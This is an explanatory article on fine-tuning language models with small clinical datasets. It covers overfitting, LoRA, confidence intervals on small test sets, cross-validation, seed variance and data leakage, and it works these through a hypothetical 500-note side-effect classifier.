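# Fine-Tuning Language Models on Small Clinical Datasets: Overfitting, Missing Medical Knowledge and Tests of Generalisation

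## What fine-tuning on a small clinical dataset involves

Fine-tuning trains a language model further on examples of one task, after a much larger first round of training on general text. In medicine, the task is usually to find a particular fact in a document written by a clinician, such as a discharge summary or an X-ray report. The fact might be whether the patient smokes or whether a drug made them ill. Clinicians mark the right answers in a few hundred documents, and researchers train the model on most of these and test it on the rest. The scores can be high, but researchers disagree about how far a high score on so few documents is evidence that the model could do the task elsewhere.

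### Pretraining

A language model is a program that uses a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, to turn text into a prediction. Pretraining, the first round of training, sets these weights by having the model predict missing words in enormous quantities of text. It needs no human labels because the text already contains the right answers. Encoder models such as BERT (2018) predict hidden words in a sentence from the words on both sides. Decoder models such as GPT and Llama predict the next word (strictly the next token, which may be a piece of a word) from the words before it, so they can also write text.

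*A Study of Large Language Models for Patient Information Extraction* (Peng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) covers both encoder and decoder models. GatorTron, a clinical encoder, was pretrained on more than 90 billion words of medical text. GatorTronGPT, a related decoder, was pretrained on 277 billion words, 82 billion of them clinical. Pretraining teaches a model some medical knowledge along with grammar and spelling, because the model can better predict the word after "metformin for her type 2" if its weights somehow encode that metformin treats diabetes. Researchers still disagree about how much medical knowledge models learn this way and how reliable it is.

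### The loss, the updates and when to stop

Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and a set of pairs, each consisting of a text and the answer a person gave for it. The model computes a probability for every possible answer, and a formula, the loss, turns its error into a number. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for one example is

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the correct answer)

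If a note records a side effect and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.30, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes. When the answer is a passage of text, the loss is the sum of the losses on its tokens. *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026), a study of a small model that drafts clinical notes, counts the loss only on the words of the response, so that the model cannot lower its loss by reproducing its instructions.

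Training then works out the gradient, which is the amount by which the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

In practice, researchers use versions of this rule that adjust the step size for each weight, and they average the gradient over a batch of examples before each step. For full fine-tuning, Peng and colleagues used batches of eight and a learning rate of 0.00002. An epoch is one pass through all the training examples. With 350 training notes and batches of eight, an epoch takes 44 steps, so three epochs take 132.

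Any feature of the text that makes the right label more probable will lower the loss, whether it is a sound medical reason for the answer or an accident of the dataset. Given enough epochs, a model with hundreds of millions of weights can bring its loss on 350 notes close to zero by fitting details peculiar to those notes, while its performance on new notes stalls or gets worse. The usual guard against this overfitting is early stopping, in which researchers check the model at intervals on labelled notes kept out of training and stop once the results no longer improve. Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a natural language processing system using transformer-based models*, trained models to detect drug side effects in hospital notes. They allowed three epochs for most models and ten for one that handles long documents, with a rule to stop after two checks without an improvement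 of at least 0.001. In the note-drafting study, the researchers instead trained for three epochs, saved a version every 100 steps and kept the one with the lowest loss on the held-back notes.

### LoRA

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. For a model with billions of weights this takes a great deal of memory, and each task leaves behind another full-size copy of the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. A layer of the network multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights, W. LoRA keeps W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B:

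output = Wx + BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r (the rank) is a small number that the researcher chooses. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, A and B together hold 131,072, under one percent as many. B starts out as all zeros, so the model at first behaves exactly as it did after pretraining. Training then changes only A and B, so the result can be stored in a small file. *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026) adapts a model of 596 million weights to medical examination questions, and the whole adaptation is a 40-megabyte file stored separately from the unchanged base model.

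Groups tend to choose a fine-tuning method based on the model's size. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Evidence Localization in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2026) uses full fine-tuning for the smaller encoder models and parameter-efficient methods, the family that includes LoRA, for the large ones. Peng and colleagues warn that full fine-tuning of very large models needs large datasets to prevent overfitting. LoRA trains far fewer values, but this doesn't guarantee that it is safe on a small dataset. When Hu and colleagues applied it to RoBERTa base, an encoder model with 125 million weights, they still trained 0.3 million values, which would be more than 800 for every note in a training set of 350. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures, so what holds for one may not hold for the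 other.

### Clinical tasks and the size of their datasets

The simplest clinical task is classification, which gives a whole document one label. Much of the public data for this and other tasks comes from a series of research challenges that began as i2b2 and continues as n2c2 (National NLP Clinical Challenges). n2c2's *Data Sets* lists 502 discharge summaries labelled for smoking status. Concept extraction marks the words that name a disease, a drug or a test, and relation extraction links them, for example a drug to the rash it caused. Question answering takes a question about a record and finds the answer in it. One question-answering dataset, RadQA, has 1,009 radiology reports from only 100 patients, according to *RadLing* (2023). Drafting produces new text, such as a clinical note from the transcript of a consultation. Drafting datasets range from the 9,250 training pairs of the note-drafting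 study above to the seven Finnish conversations of *Evaluating Fine-Tuned LLM Model For Medical Transcription* (2026).

For classification and extraction, a few hundred documents is normal. Chaturvedi, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of Training Corpus Size for Clinical Text Classification*, report that projects usually use 200 to 500 and seldom justify the number. Their own experiments point to about 600. The standard public datasets are not much larger. Peng and colleagues count 871 notes in the 2010 i2b2 dataset, 505 in the 2018 n2c2 dataset on drugs and their side effects, and 600 chest X-ray reports in RadGraph. The organisers of the 2010 dataset list 349 training and 477 test notes, a total of 826. One source probably swapped two digits in the training count, since 394 training notes would make the total 871. Nazar and colleagues (2025), in *How to Design, Create,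 and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset*, write that visible gains usually take at least a few thousand examples, but they are discussing models that follow many kinds of medical instruction, which is a broader aim than finding one fact in a note.

Document counts can be misleading because the number of labels per document depends on the task. A classifier gets one label from each note. *RadGraph* (Jain, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) has 500 reports for training and validation, with 14,579 labelled concepts and 10,889 labelled relations. This gives a model far more to learn from than one label per report would, but the concepts in a report, 29 on average, share an author, a patient and a style, so they teach the model less than 29 concepts from separate reports.

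Labelled data are scarce partly because labelling takes a lot of work. Three board-certified radiologists, each with at least eight years of experience, labelled the RadGraph data after three practice rounds whose labels the team discarded. *Recognizing clinical entities in hospital discharge summaries using Structural Support Vector Machines* reports that annotators marked 72,846 concepts by hand in the 2010 i2b2 notes, about 88 per note.

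Privacy law is another reason clinical datasets are small. Before anyone outside the care team can use a note, someone has to remove names, addresses and other identifying details, under rules such as HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in the European Union. Even then, access can be restricted. Users of the n2c2 data must sign an agreement and may not pass on copies, and the organisers do not release the psychiatric notes from the 2016 challenge because of ethics board limits. The 2010 challenge data no longer include notes from one of the three contributing centres, which leaves 170 training and 256 test summaries, according to *Combining Contextualized Embeddings and Prior Knowledge for Clinical Named Entity Recognition*.

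Most groups work with the data their own hospital can provide. Isaradech, Sirikul and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Based Medication Named Entity Recognition Using Pretrained Transformer Models*, had 90 discharge summaries from one hospital in Chiang Mai. Wu and colleagues had 1,541 notes from their own centre at Vanderbilt University, a large number by these standards, but from only 112 patients.

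### The 500-note example

In a hypothetical project, a hospital wants to find notes that record a side effect of a drug. Its clinicians read 500 notes and label each one yes or no, and 150 are yes. The developers split the notes into three sets, each with 30 percent positives.

| Set | Notes | Side effect | No side effect | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 350 | 105 | 245 | Fitting the weights |
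| Validation | 50 | 15 | 35 | Choosing settings and the moment to stop |
| Test | 100 | 30 | 70 | Measuring the chosen model once |

Validation and test notes have to be separate because choosing a model's settings by their results on a set of notes is a way of fitting the model to those notes. A developer who tries twenty settings and keeps the one that does best on 50 notes has chosen partly by luck, and needs to test the model on notes that played no part in the choice. Leakage occurs when information from the test notes reaches the model or its developers before the test. Two notes about the same patient, one in training and one in the test set, can be enough to cause it, which is why Jain and colleagues put no patient in both their training and validation sets. Because notes are scarce, some groups rotate the validation set. Wu and colleagues split their training notes into five parts,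 trained on four, validated on the fifth and repeated this until each part had been used for validation, while a separate test set stayed untouched.

The 100 test notes come from the same hospital as the training notes, so this is an internal test. An external test uses notes from another hospital, period or population. RadGraph includes both kinds of test, with 50 reports from the Boston hospital that supplied its training reports and 50 from Stanford.

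Suppose the finished model flags 32 of the 100 test notes, 24 of them correctly:

| | Model: side effect | Model: none |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician: side effect | 24 | 6 |
| Clinician: none | 8 | 62 |

Precision is the share of flagged notes that are right, 24/32 = 0.75. Recall is the share of true cases that the model finds, 24/30 = 0.80. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.77

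Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 86 percent, but a program that answered "none" to every note would reach 70 percent without finding a single side effect. F1 leaves out the 62 notes for which the model correctly answered "none". The difference between accuracy and F1 matters more as cases become rarer. In the training part of the 2018 n2c2 data, Wu and colleagues found that only 5.3 percent of drug mentions have a side effect attached, so always answering "none" would be right about 95 percent of the time. For tasks with several categories, researchers either pool all decisions before computing F1 (micro-averaging) or compute it for each category and take the mean (macro-averaging), which gives a rare category the same weight as a common one.

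The example's 30 percent share of positive notes lies between the shares in two real training sets. In the 2018 n2c2 set, 78.2 percent of notes contain a side effect, because the organisers picked records whose diagnosis codes mentioned one. In the Vanderbilt set, 12.2 percent do.

### What the labelled notes might fail to teach

If pharmacists at the hospital wrote up most suspected side effects in notes that open with the heading "Medication review", a model could get many of the 105 positive training notes right by recognising the heading. The heading is a surface pattern, which means it goes with the label in this dataset but is not clinical evidence for it. The test notes come from the same wards and contain the same heading, so the F1 score of 0.77 would not reveal the problem. At a hospital where pharmacists use another form, the model could miss most cases.

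The model may also lack medical knowledge that the labels depend on. A note might read "amlodipine stopped, ankle swelling settled". The clinician labels it yes, knowing that this blood-pressure drug often makes ankles swell, though the note never calls the swelling a side effect. The 105 positive notes can't cover the side effects of every drug in a hospital pharmacy. Isaradech and colleagues give a small real example from Thai prescriptions, in which doctors write "fluimucil (100)" and omit the unit because that drug is always measured in milligrams.

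Many researchers think this second worry is misplaced. They argue that pretraining has already supplied the link between amlodipine and swollen ankles many times over, so the labelled notes only have to teach the answer format and the local definition of a case. Chaturvedi and colleagues make this argument when they write that a pretrained model "begins with a rich representation rather than starting from scratch". The Vanderbilt annotators' local definition, for example, counted a dose change due to a side effect as positive even where the note did not spell out the reason, and counted a drug that simply failed to work as negative. A model could not learn those conventions from general medical text, but it might learn them from a few dozen examples of each. If these researchers are right, the number of examples a project needs depends on how intricate its conventions are, and hardly at all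 on how much medical knowledge there is. Hu and colleagues designed LoRA on a similar premise, the hypothesis that adapting a model takes only a simple, low-rank change to its weights.

This reply answers the worry about knowledge much better than the worry about surface patterns. A model may well have the fact about amlodipine in its weights and still come to rely on the pharmacists' heading, if the heading lowers the loss sooner.

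Different kinds of evidence address different parts of the disagreement. Calculations and simulations can show how far a score from 30 positive test notes might vary by chance. Researchers can re-run a published analysis with stricter splits to find out whether leakage raised its score. Studies in which several clinicians label the same notes measure how well defined the right answer is. Training on more and more examples shows where the score levels off, though only for notes like those in the dataset. Experimenters can delete or alter parts of the text, such as the heading, and see whether the answers change, to learn what a model relies on. Testing a model on medical questions before and after fine-tuning can show whether its knowledge grew, stayed the same or shrank, and other experiments check whether it has memorised patients' text or changed its behaviour on unrelated tasks. Trials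 at other hospitals, in later years and in daily use test most directly whether a model works beyond the source of its training data. However, a lower score in these trials doesn't show what caused it, because a missing heading, a missing fact and a different local definition of a side effect can all lower the score.

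## Calculations and simulations of what small data splits can show

A test score is an estimate made from a sample. The hospital in the 500-note example wants to know how often its model would be right on all the notes its wards will produce, but it has checked only 100. A different 100 notes from the same wards would probably have given a different score. Probability theory can estimate the likely size of that difference without anyone labelling more notes. Researchers can also simulate data with a true answer they set in advance, then check whether the usual ways of scoring a model recover it.

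### The margin of error on 100 test notes

If the test notes are a random sample and the model's errors on them are independent of each other, the number of right answers varies from sample to sample like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a weighted coin. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured share, p, and the true one:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where n is the number of notes. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of p, and intervals made this way should contain the true share about 95 times in 100. The example's accuracy of 86 percent has a standard error of 3.5 points, which makes the margin about 7 points either way (at 85 percent it is also 7). The true accuracy could plausibly be 79 percent or 93 percent.

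Recall is much less certain, because only the 30 notes that record a side effect count towards it. The model found 24 of them, so p is 0.80, the standard error is 7.3 points and the margin is about 14 points. The hospital can't tell whether its model misses one side effect in three or one in seventeen. Precision is 24 out of 32 flagged notes, with a margin of 15 points. Projects with real notes run into the same problem, including a study of drug side effects in Manitoba.

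Even these margins are slightly too narrow, because the formula relies on a bell-curve approximation that is poor for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small tests of models whose true accuracy was known. With 100 test items, the standard 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time. The formula fails completely at the extremes. A model that found all 30 side effects would get a recall of 100 percent with a margin of zero, even though it could still miss side effects in other notes.

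Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927 and needs only a pocket calculator:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 24 out of 30, the 95 percent Wilson interval is 63 to 90 percent, while the simpler normal approximation gives 66 to 94. For 30 out of 30, the Wilson interval is 89 to 100 percent.

Calculating an interval for F1 takes another step because F1 isn't a simple proportion of notes. It depends only on the 38 notes that the model, the clinician or both marked as positive. Both marked 24 of these, and the proportion J = 24/38 has a Wilson interval of 47 to 77 percent. Since F1 equals 2J/(1 + J), the F1 score of 0.77 has an interval of about 0.64 to 0.87.

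These calculations treat the 100 notes as independent, which they aren't if several come from one patient. If each patient contributes m notes, and r is the correlation between the model's errors on two notes about the same patient, then 100 notes carry about as much information as 100/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With four notes per patient and r = 0.3, the 100 notes are equivalent to about 53 independent ones, and the margin on accuracy grows from 7 points to more than 9. The Vanderbilt notes average almost 14 per patient, so the correction could matter a great deal there. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard adjustment for clustered data also gave intervals with the wrong coverage when the test was small.

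Comparisons between models are also less reliable than they look. Suppose a second model scores 82 percent on the same 100 notes, against 86 for the first. The two models will agree on most notes, so the difference comes only from the notes that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If there are 12 such notes and the first model is right on 8 of them, two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven 39 percent of the time.

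### How many test notes a given margin needs

Solving the same formula for n gives the number of notes needed for a chosen margin m:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

Measuring a recall of 80 percent to within 5 points requires 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or 246, notes with a side effect. At the example's 30 percent prevalence, clinicians would need to read about 820 notes to find that many, which is more than the whole project has, even before setting any aside for training. At the 12.2 percent prevalence of the Vanderbilt training notes, they would need to read about 2,000.

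The margin is squared in the formula, so halving it takes four times as many notes. Small projects therefore tend to accept wide intervals and look for ways to use each labelled note more than once.

### Picking the best of several versions

Sampling error is as likely to lower a model's score as to raise it, but choosing the version with the highest score biases that version's score upward.

Suppose the developers try 20 versions, with different learning rates and numbers of epochs, and each would be right on exactly 80 percent of future notes. On the 50 validation notes, each version's score has a standard error of 5.7 points, so some will reach 86 percent by luck and others will get 74. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores 89.9 percent on average, and in 63 percent of such projects it scores at least 90. Its validation score would be about 10 points too high, even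 though it is no better than the other versions. Its score on the test notes would still average 80 percent, because those notes played no part in the choice.

In practice the inflation is smaller because the errors are not independent. The versions start from the same pretrained weights and learn from the same 350 notes, so they tend to fail on the same difficult cases. A lucky draw of easy validation notes then lifts all the scores together and doesn't separate the versions. For 20 versions, a rough rule is

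expected best score = true score + 1.87 × standard error × √(1 − r)

where r is the correlation between two versions' errors.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The models were right about 84 percent of the time, and any two of them gave the same label to 93.1 percent of examples on average. If their errors had been independent, one would have been right and the other wrong on about 27 percent of examples. The real figure was at most 6.9 percent, the share of examples they labelled differently, which puts r at about 0.74 or higher. With r at 0.75, the best of the 20 versions in the example would score about 85 percent. Versions with different settings probably resemble each other less than McCoy's did, since those differed only in their random starting point, so the true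 inflation for such a project would be between 5 and 10 points.

Choosing the best of several analyses can also produce a good score when there is nothing to learn. In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) used brain scans of a volunteer looking at faces or places and swapped the labels in every other session, so no method should have beaten 50 percent. He then ran almost 50 standard analysis pipelines that differed in routine choices such as how much to smooth the images. With all 12 sessions, the scores ranged from 44 to 52 percent, but with four sessions, some pipelines reached 71 percent. A researcher who had only four sessions and published the best of several pipelines would have reported a false finding.

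### K-fold and nested cross-validation

Cross-validation uses every labelled note for both training and testing. In five-fold cross-validation, the developers shuffle the 500 notes and split them into five groups of 100, keeping each patient's notes in one group. Each group serves as the test set once, just as the Vanderbilt team rotated its validation set. The developers restart from the pretrained weights in each round and average the five scores. Because all 150 positive notes now count towards recall, the margin of error for recall would shrink from 14 points to about 6 if the errors were independent.

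This works as long as the developers fixed everything else beforehand. If they use the same five scores to choose among 20 settings and then report the winner's average, they are back to picking the best of 20. Nested cross-validation separates the choosing from the scoring by putting one cross-validation inside another:

1. Set aside one group of 100 notes.
2. Divide the other 400 into five groups of 80. For each of the 20 settings, train on 320 notes and score on 80, rotate through the five groups and average.
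3. Train a fresh model on all 400 notes with the setting that did best, and score it once on the 100 notes set aside.
4. Repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of setting, with each of the other groups of 100 set aside, and average the five scores.

In nested cross-validation, the inner search takes as many training runs as the product of outer folds, inner folds and settings, here 5 × 5 × 20 = 500 (Barnard, 2026, *RobustModelMaker*). That is feasible for a small encoder and a few hundred notes, but takes a lot of computation for a model with billions of weights. The Vanderbilt team's arrangement amounts to a single round of the outer loop. It avoids the selection bias with a fifth of the computation, but its score again depends on a single test set.

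Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, measured how much it matters to keep test data separate from feature selection and tuning. They simulated datasets of 20 to 1,000 subjects, giving each subject 50 random numbers and a random label, so that the true accuracy of any classifier was 50 percent. Each classifier was trained to predict the label from the most promising of the 50 numbers. When the researchers selected those numbers and tuned the classifier's settings on all the data before running ten-fold cross-validation, the estimated accuracy was well above 50 percent. The excess was largest in small samples but remained at 1,000 subjects. Nested cross-validation and a simple held-out test set both gave estimates of about 50 percent at every sample size.

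Vabalas and colleagues also tested the two leaks separately. Picking the features on the full data inflated the scores at every sample size. Tuning on the full data did much less harm. With that leak alone, one of the two classifiers scored above chance at 56 percent of the sample sizes, and the simpler one at only 2 percent. Developers who fine-tune a language model don't usually pick features from a list, but they do something very similar if they read all 500 notes to compile a list of side-effect words or to decide which sections of a note to feed to the model. How large the effect is for a fine-tuned language model is an open question, since the study simulated much simpler programs.

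The same team collected 55 published studies that used machine learning to tell autistic from non-autistic people. The studies had a median of 80 subjects, and smaller studies tended to report higher accuracy (the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of sample size was −0.70). Leaky validation may explain part of this. Varoquaux, who found the same pattern in brain imaging, also suggests that journals are more likely to publish small studies that got high accuracy by chance, and that large studies may include more varied patients, who are harder to classify.

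### How far off a cross-validated score can be

Cross-validated scores still vary around the true accuracy after the bias is removed. Varoquaux trained a simple classifier on simulated data, adjusted so that the classifier would be 75 percent accurate, and compared its cross-validated score with its accuracy on 10,000 new cases. With 100 samples, he found errors of about 10 points either way, as he had with real brain scans. The coin-tossing formula alone gives 7. (Both figures cover the middle 90 percent of outcomes, whereas the intervals above cover 95 percent.) The rest of the error comes from variation in the training itself and from the dependence between folds. Estimating the uncertainty from the spread of scores across folds, as researchers often do, gave at best 0.7 times the true margin of error in his simulations.

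Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, explain why the usual intervals are too narrow. For n notes in k folds, the variance of the average error is

(a₁ + (n/k − 1)a₂ + (n − n/k)a₃) / n

where a₁ is the variance of the error on one note, a₂ the covariance between the errors on two notes in the same fold, and a₃ the covariance between errors on notes in different folds. The usual interval sets a₂ and a₃ to zero. They are typically positive, because notes in the same fold face the same model, and a note tested in one fold helps to train the models for the others. For the 500-note example the bracket is a₁ + 99a₂ + 400a₃, so very small covariances add up. If every pair of errors had a correlation of just 0.0033, the variance would be 2.7 times what the usual formula gives, and the margin on an accuracy of 86 percent would go from 3 points to 5.

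In their example, with 90 observations and 1,000 features of which only four mattered, intervals that should have missed the true error 10 percent of the time missed it 31 percent of the time. To reach the intended 10 percent, the intervals would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide. They propose a more elaborate scheme to estimate the width of the interval. They also call it nested cross-validation, but it differs from the nested procedure described above, which is used to choose settings without bias.

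Bates and colleagues also prove that, for ordinary linear regression, a cross-validated score is closer to the average error rate of all the models that the same recipe would produce from other training sets of the same size than to the error rate of the fitted model. A hospital wants to know the second of these for the model it is about to install. If a second dataset had the same features but freshly drawn outcomes, its cross-validation score would be just as good a guide to the first model's error as the first model's own score. The proof covers only linear models, but if something similar holds for fine-tuning, cross-validation is a good way to compare recipes and a weaker way to estimate the error of a particular fine-tuned model. A held-out test set does measure the installed model's error, provided that nobody retrains the model afterwards.

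Barnard describes nested cross-validation as removing the inflation but increasing the variance. Part of that difference in variance is misleading, since Vabalas and colleagues found that leaky scores from samples smaller than 60 varied little partly because so many had reached 100 percent. But unbiased scores from small samples do vary widely. *Is K-fold Cross Validation the Best Model Selection Method for Machine Learning?* (Gorriz, Martin Clemente and colleagues, 2024) simulated laboratories with 20 samples each, studying an effect that a classifier could detect with about 90 percent accuracy. The laboratories would often get figures of around 85 or above 95 percent.

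Nested scores also tend to understate the final model's accuracy. In the 500-note example, the models that produce the score learn from 400 notes, with settings chosen on 320, while the final model could learn from all 500. When Vabalas and colleagues repeated their simulation with a real signal in the data, accuracy kept rising until about 700 samples, so a score from 400 would have understated the accuracy of a model trained on 500. A team needs the outer loop more as it tries more versions, but a team that fixes its settings in advance has little reason to use nesting, because plain five-fold cross-validation then has no selection bias.

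### Runs that differ only in the random seed

Fine-tuning also involves chance. A random seed is a number that determines the order of the training notes and the starting values of any new weights, such as the matrix A in LoRA. Two runs with the same notes and settings but different seeds end with different weights.

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT 2,100 times on four language tasks, varying only the random seeds. On three tasks with 2,500 to 8,600 training examples, the standard deviation between runs was 6 to 10 points, because some runs went wrong partway through training and did little better than always guessing the most common answer. On the fourth task, with 67,000 examples, it was 0.3 points. The best validation score kept rising even after hundreds of runs, and on one task it beat earlier published results for the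 same model by 7 points. That task has 277 validation examples, so some of the gain probably came from the selection luck described above.

More recent work also found that results can vary widely with the random seed, though not on every task. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) tested only RoBERTa-large, a model from 2019, on 13 tasks with five seeds each. On COPA, a task of choosing the likelier cause or effect of an event, with 400 training examples, accuracy averaged 73.2 percent with a standard deviation of 12.8 points. Two runs gave the same answer to only 67.6 percent of questions, compared with about 60 percent expected if their errors were unrelated. On CB, which has 250 training examples, accuracy averaged 98.8 percent with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, although the test had no more than 57 items.

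A small training set therefore doesn't guarantee unstable runs. Across the 13 tasks, Zhou and colleagues found only a weak correlation (−0.25) between training size and the spread between runs. One task, judging whether one text implies another, appears in both benchmark collections they used, with about 2,500 training examples each time. The standard deviation was 18.2 points in one collection and 0.5 in the other. The listed training settings differ in the learning rate, which was twice as high in the unstable case. This is a single comparison, and the test sets also differed, but it suggests that a group with unstable runs should try a lower learning rate before concluding that it needs more notes.

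Seed effects persist in current models and with large training sets. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used LoRA to adapt models of 21 to 36 billion weights to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times on 59,107 examples, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than any difference between datasets and recipes that they had been trying to interpret, while the sampling error on their 1,000 test items was only 3.4 points either way. Between two otherwise identical runs, recall for one of three answer categories fell from 84.7 to 17.3 percent because the second model answered "unknown" where the first answered "true". If retraining shifted a side-effect classifier between "yes" and "no" in this way, clinicians would get different answers from the same records.

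They also give the number of runs needed to detect a true difference Δ between two recipes, at the usual 5 percent significance level and with a 90 percent chance of success:

runs per recipe = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. Their σ of 4.4 points, itself a rough figure from three runs, implies 11 runs per recipe to detect a difference of 6.3 points and about 40 to detect one of 3.2. They could not afford either.

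Clinical evidence is more reassuring. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* (2026) tested models that decide whether a radiology report affirms or rules out a finding, training each configuration three times on different random samples of reports. The median standard deviation of F1 was 0.015 with 42 to 840 training examples and 0.006 with 1,260 to 4,200. The largest standard deviation was 0.077, with 252 examples. Negation is a narrow task that depends largely on a few phrases such as "no evidence of", so tasks that need more interpretation could well be less stable.

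Whether the choice of seed or the choice of test notes adds more uncertainty depends largely on the size of the test set. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) used 100 seeds per model and found that resampling the test data produced only about a tenth of the spread that changing the seed did. With 100 test notes, sampling error has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Adding seed variation with a standard deviation of 1.5 points would raise the margin of error from about 7 points to 7.4, and a standard deviation of 6 points would nearly double it. The combined margin is appropriate for judging a training recipe, or for a hospital that plans to retrain its model each year. A hospital that installs the exact model it tested can ignore seed variation, because the test measured that model.

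Researchers seldom examine random effects this closely. In *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) found 415 papers that address these effects, 254 of which acknowledge the problem without investigating it. They warn that changing the seed can be enough to reorder a ranking of models.

### When future notes differ from the sample

Every interval so far describes future notes drawn from the same source as the test notes. If future notes differ in a known way, a calculation can sometimes correct for the difference. The example's model finds 80 percent of side effects and wrongly flags 11.4 percent of the other notes. If those two rates held on a ward where 12.2 percent of notes record a side effect, as in the Vanderbilt training set, precision would drop from 75 percent to 49 percent. The calculation is reliable only if both rates are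 the same on the new ward, which the 100 test notes cannot establish.

McCoy and colleagues trained 100 BERT models that differed only in their random seed. All of them scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on the usual test. The researchers then tested them on sentence pairs built so that matching words would mislead. In one kind, the models had to judge whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", which it doesn't. Accuracy on this kind ranged from 0 to 66 percent. No confidence interval around the usual score could have revealed this variation, since the usual scores were almost identical.

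D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source. These models can behave very differently elsewhere, and the held-out score can't be used to choose between them. They distinguish this from cases where relying on the wrong feature improves the held-out score. In one such case, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious skin lesions and a model learned to rely on the ink. A model that ignored the ink would have scored worse on the ordinary test.

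Both problems could arise with the pharmacists' "Medication review" heading. If the heading predicts the label better than the clinical text does, a well-trained model will tend to use it whatever the seed. If the two predict equally well, one run may rely on the heading and another on the ankle swelling, and both could score 0.77 on the 100 test notes. Labelling 720 more notes from the same wards would narrow the interval on recall to 5 points either way, but those notes would also contain the heading, so the two models would still score about the same.

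## Repeated analyses of the same data with stricter splits

Dividing the existing notes differently can sometimes reveal that a model relies on a local heading. In a repeated analysis, researchers keep the data and training recipe the same and change only the rule that assigns notes to the training and test sets. If the score falls under a stricter rule, some of the original score probably came from overlap between the two sets. The check takes more computing time but needs no new labels.

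### How information crosses a split

The most familiar source of overlap between training and test data is having several notes about one patient. Suppose the 500 notes came from 125 patients with four notes each, and the developers split the notes at random. About 97 of the 100 test notes would then concern a patient who also appears in the training notes. With two notes per patient, the figure would be about 70. A model could learn that the retired welder with the hip replacement had a side effect, and give the same answer when another of his notes appears in the test set. *Learning to Write Notes in Electronic Health Records* (2018) gives this risk as the reason for placing each patient in only one set.

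A model can recognise a patient without a name, because ordinary details can identify them. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies for Multimodal Chest X-Ray* (2026) examines a dataset of 29,083 X-rays, each accompanied by 11 values from the patient's record. These values are the same on all of a patient's X-rays, and only 152 of the 9,821 combinations belong to more than one patient, so a combination usually identifies one person. The diagnosis labels are also the same on all of a patient's X-rays, even those taken years apart, so a model that recognises the combination can repeat the labels it learned from the patient's other X-rays.

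Clinicians often begin today's note by copying yesterday's, so two notes about one patient can share whole paragraphs. Some record systems also store both a draft and a signed version of the same note. Templates repeat text across patients, such as the pharmacists' "Medication review" heading, and keeping each patient on one side of the split does not remove that overlap.

Developers can also leak information before they divide the notes. Any step that learns from the data, such as choosing a vocabulary or filling in missing values, should use only the training notes. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) follows this rule for both. Resampling is riskier, because developers with few positive notes sometimes duplicate them so that the model sees more. If they copied each of the 150 side-effect notes once before splitting,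 about 70 percent of the positive test notes would have an exact copy in the training set.

Some leakage occurs within the note itself, and no way of splitting the data can remove it. In tasks that predict what will happen to a patient, a note may already mention the decision the model is supposed to forecast. The same 2026 study therefore masks wording about discharge and its timing before training.

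Test notes can also leak into a model through pretraining. BlueBERT and ClinicalBERT, two encoder models for medical text, were pretrained partly on MIMIC-III, a widely shared collection of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. The 2018 n2c2 notes on drug side effects come from the same collection, so the pretraining data may have included some of the test notes. It would not have included their labels, which probably limits the benefit. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* raises the same concern about radiology tests of models pretrained on huge amounts of open data. Re-splitting the data can't fix this, but testing on a hospital's own unpublished notes avoids it.

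### Splitting by patient, author or date

To split by patient, developers put all of each patient's notes in just one of the training, validation and test sets. *Detection of Self-Harm in Electronic Mental Health Records* splits 1,352 labelled examples this way, with 1,084 for training and 268 for testing. The sets can be uneven if a few patients have dozens of notes each, and developers may have to try several assignments to keep the share of positive notes similar across sets.

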